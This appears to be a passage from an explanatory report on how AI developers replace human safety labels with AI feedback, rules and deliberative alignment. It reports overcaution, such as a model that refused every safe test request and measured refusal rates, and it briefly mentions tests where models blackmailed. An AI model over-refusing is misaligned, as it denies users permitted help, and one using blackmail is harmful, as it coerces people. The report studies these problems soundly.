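The AI judge agreed with the human labels on harm about 70% of the time. By comparison, Anthropic's own researchers had agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time on a smaller sample. These agreement rates don't show whose labels were right. On summaries, the largest PaLM 2 judge agreed with people 78.0% of the time, and the smallest 62.7%. The judges, especially the smaller ones, also tended to favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers showed them each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

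In another version, Lee and colleagues skipped the reward model and used a language model as a judge to score each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. This avoids the problem of outdated comparisons, because the judge scores the model's current answers. People preferred this version's summaries 60% of the time over those from a version trained on labels from a judge of the same size. The judge has to run throughout training, though, so the developer saves on labels but pays more for computing.

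Lambert describes human data as "high-noise and low-bias". AI labels tend to be low-noise and high-bias. If an AI judge doesn't recognise a slur in Hausa, it will mislabel nearly every pair containing that slur, and collecting a million more labels from it will only repeat the mistake. Lambert recommends that developers who are starting out try AI feedback first, but expects larger projects to add human feedback eventually. Lee and colleagues think that human experts following strict policies should remain the standard in fields such as medicine and law.

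### Turning a safety policy into rules

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) gives further reasons for replacing human safety labels: they are slow and expensive to collect, go out of date when the policy changes, and depend on instructions that are hard to convey. In one experiment, some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users in other countries.

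The researchers also made a less obvious mistake when they asked annotators for varied answers to each prompt without specifying how many safe prompts should have an unnecessary refusal among the bad answers. Only a third of the safe prompts had one. After training, the model refused every safe request in the test set, even though safety comparisons made up just 1% of the reward model's data. The researchers fixed this by inserting refusals from a handwritten list of about 50.

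Their alternative breaks the policy into simple statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward for answer c to prompt p is

R(p, c) = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁(p, c) + w₂φ₂(p, c) + ...

where each φ is usually one of those probabilities and each w is a weight. A judgemental refusal might lose points for its tone but still score higher than an answer containing forbidden instructions. To set the weights, the researchers had a model write good and bad answers to each prompt, then adjusted the weights until the rewards ranked them correctly. This takes a few minutes on a laptop.

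The only new human safety labels were the researchers' judgements of 518 answers, which they used to improve the grading model's instructions. For the version trained on human data, annotators rated nearly 27,000 answers, four for each of about 6,700 prompts. The researchers checked several statements for each of the 518 answers, so the difference in effort was smaller than the difference in the number of answers, but it was still large.

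| Safety training | Unsafe answers, human test | Refused safe prompts, human test | Unsafe answers to risky WildChat prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 1.9% | 14.3% |
| Human labels | 0.0% | 15.3% | 1.2% |
| Rules | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.8% |

Mu and colleagues combined the two results of the human test into an F1 score, 2SU/(S + U), where S is the percentage of answers that are not unsafe and U is the percentage of safe prompts that the model doesn't refuse. The score treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. The model trained with the rules scored 97.1, and the one trained on human labels scored 91.7. Even the model with no safety training did better than the one trained on human labels, with 95.8.

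If there are equal numbers of prompts of each kind, the human labels would be better for a developer who thinks an unsafe answer is more than about 4.5 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. On the WildChat prompts, the model trained with rules gave unsafe answers about four times as often as the one trained on human labels, according to the grader used in the table, and 22 times as often according to OpenAI's own rule-based grader.

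With rules, a developer can change this balance without buying more labels. In one experiment on a smaller model, the researchers set much larger weights by hand. The model became about as safe as the one trained on human labels while refusing far fewer harmless requests. They also added the rules to a reward model trained on human safety labels, and refusals of safe prompts fell by 16 percentage points, which suggests that old human data can remain useful even after its faults are known.

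The method needs a strong grading model. The largest model judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the next size down and 43.8% for the smallest. The method also needs a policy that people can write as clear rules. The example policy covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and a separate moderation model helped find relevant prompts. A harm that neither the policy nor the moderation model covers would go unpenalized.

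### Teaching the policy directly

In RLHF, a model must infer the policy from thousands of judgements. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that this wastes data and leaves the policy's limits unclear. It introduces a method, first used for the o-series reasoning models, that teaches the model the text of the policy directly.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It gives the model a prompt and the relevant part of the safety policy, and the model reasons about the policy before answering. A second model, which is also given the policy, filters the results. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the filtered results, so it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, OpenAI applies reinforcement learning, using scores from the second model.

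No one has to write or label an answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user sends an encoded request for a way to pay for a pornographic website without being traced by the police. The model decodes it, reasons that the user wants help evading the law, and declines. OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o at both resisting attacks and answering harmless requests, and that the training generalised well to unfamiliar safety situations. The results are encouraging, but o1 was also a better reasoner than GPT-4o, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the new training.

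The method saves the cost of demonstrations and comparisons, but OpenAI still needs prompts sorted by safety category and a model that can apply the policy well. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) tested reasoning models of different sizes as teachers for weaker models, and found that the larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts. A developer that uses a small teacher may therefore be training on more harmful answers.

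By 2026 the leading developers described using a mix of these methods. OpenAI's safety training for GPT-5 builds on deliberative alignment. Anthropic had Claude write the advice dataset that reduced blackmail in its tests, but its 2026 system card says it still pays workers to choose between answers, among other tasks. Lambert calls AI feedback a default method in the research literature, but that doesn't show what share of these companies' safety comparisons comes from models.

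### Prompts written by models

Having a model write prompts saves annotators from inventing them. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic added 369,000 generated prompts to 137,000 existing ones for greater variety, and found that reinforcement learning worked about as efficiently on the new prompts as on the old.

Anthropic relied on generated prompts even more heavily for *Constitutional AI*. Its reinforcement learning used about 674,000 red-team prompts, of which people wrote 6%, and about 610,000 helpfulness prompts, of which people wrote 22%.

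Generated prompts train the model about as efficiently as human-written ones, which is a good reason to use them but weak evidence that they cover new subjects. Close imitations of the human prompts would also train the model at about the same rate. To show wider coverage, researchers would have to sort both sets of prompts by subject or test the model on requests missing from the human-written set.

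Generated prompts can inherit gaps because the model sees only about ten human prompts at a time. If a type of request makes up a share q of the human prompts, the probability that ten random examples include none of that type is

(1 - q)¹⁰

If a type makes up one prompt in 1,000, there is a 99% chance that none of the ten examples will be of that type. Ganguli and colleagues found no requests for harmful software in their red-team data, so for those requests the chance is 100%. The model could still write one because it knows about malware from pretraining, but nothing in the ten examples would prompt it to. Common subjects appear in nearly every batch, so the model writes many more prompts about them.

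Even when a model writes a new kind of prompt, the reward model may be unable to score the answers reliably, because reward models are least reliable on unfamiliar prompts. The prompts that would widen coverage most are therefore also the most likely to need new human comparisons.

Evidence about the variety of generated prompts is mixed. A model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 generated examples was a worse assistant than one trained on LIMA's thousand chosen ones, although the two datasets differed in their answers as well as their prompts. In the collection of generated prompts in 44 languages, prompts that a model adapted to local culture revealed more failures than prompts it only translated. Better instructions can therefore add some variety, but somebody has to know what to ask for. To fill gaps that people have already found, a developer could give the model a list of neglected subjects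 taken from summaries of real use, or assign it a harm, a setting and a type of user for each prompt.

### Sending the hard cases to people

A developer can get some labels from people and others from a language model. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a system that decides which comparisons should go to each. Using 10,000 comparisons labeled by both, they trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mixture of human and AI labels. They then searched for the mixture with the best predicted performance.

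Reward models trained on the chosen mixture of human and AI labels did better than those trained on either kind alone. The method also worked on three other datasets, where the researchers simulated collecting human labels selectively. Miranda and colleagues found that human labels were especially useful for prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex intentions. A plausible reason is that a model can handle the obvious cases, and people may disagree too much about the hardest ones for their labels to help.

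Lee and colleagues, however, saw no improvement over human feedback alone when they combined human and AI feedback. The benefit may therefore depend on choosing which cases people judge, rather than simply pooling the two kinds of label.

The main measured benefit of *Hybrid Preferences* is a better reward model, and the money saved depends on how many cases still go to people. If h is the share that people label, Lee and colleagues' prices give an average cost of

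0.67h + 0.06(1 - h)

Sending a quarter of comparisons to people would bring the average cost to about 21 cents per comparison, 68% less than sending all of them. The initial 10,000 comparisons with both labels would cost about $7,300. A developer would save 46 cents on each later comparison and recover the initial cost after roughly 16,000 of them.

For safety, the weakness of sending only hard cases to people is that the system has to identify them. An AI judge may assign a high-confidence label to a phrase that is harmless in most places and threatening in one, so the case would never reach a person who would recognise the threat. Sending people the cases where two AI judges disagree has the same problem if both were trained on similar text. A developer can reduce the risk by also sending people a random sample of the cases that look easy.

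### What people still have to do

People have to set the policy, even when an AI applies it. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have already agreed on what counts as unsafe and how the model should respond. Bai and colleagues say they chose their 16 principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and that a larger group should develop future ones. A written policy at least lets outsiders read the principles and object to one of them, whereas nobody could work out the policy implied by 180,000 comparisons just by reading them.

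Teams that use AI judges also have to check them. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* notes that AI judges are hard to calibrate and can be biased, unstable and sensitive to how the scoring instructions are written. In OpenAI's rules experiment, automatic labels decided whether the model should answer or refuse each prompt. People agreed with only 85% of the "answer" labels. In the other 15% of cases, the rules may have rewarded answers that a human would have withheld.

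Checking takes far fewer labels than training. A standard method estimates the true rate of unsafe answers as

judge's rate on all answers + (people's rate on a sample - judge's rate on the same sample)

Suppose a judge marks 4% of 100,000 answers as unsafe. In a random sample of 1,000, it marks 3.5% and people mark 5.5%, so adding the difference of 2 percentage points to the judge's 4% gives a corrected estimate of 6%. If the judge and the people disagreed about 3% of the sample, this estimate would be about as precise as one from 1,750 human labels without the judge. The human sample has to be random, and the people have to be able to recognise the harm. For answers too complex for people to compare unaided, Asghari and colleagues suggest having a person check a model's explanation of why one answer is better.

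The hardest job to hand over to a model is noticing a harm that nobody has identified yet. For example, an AI judge following existing rules could keep giving top scores to replies that offer a US hotline number to someone in Lagos, where it is useless. Once a person notices the problem, a developer can quickly write a rule about it and have a model apply it to every answer.
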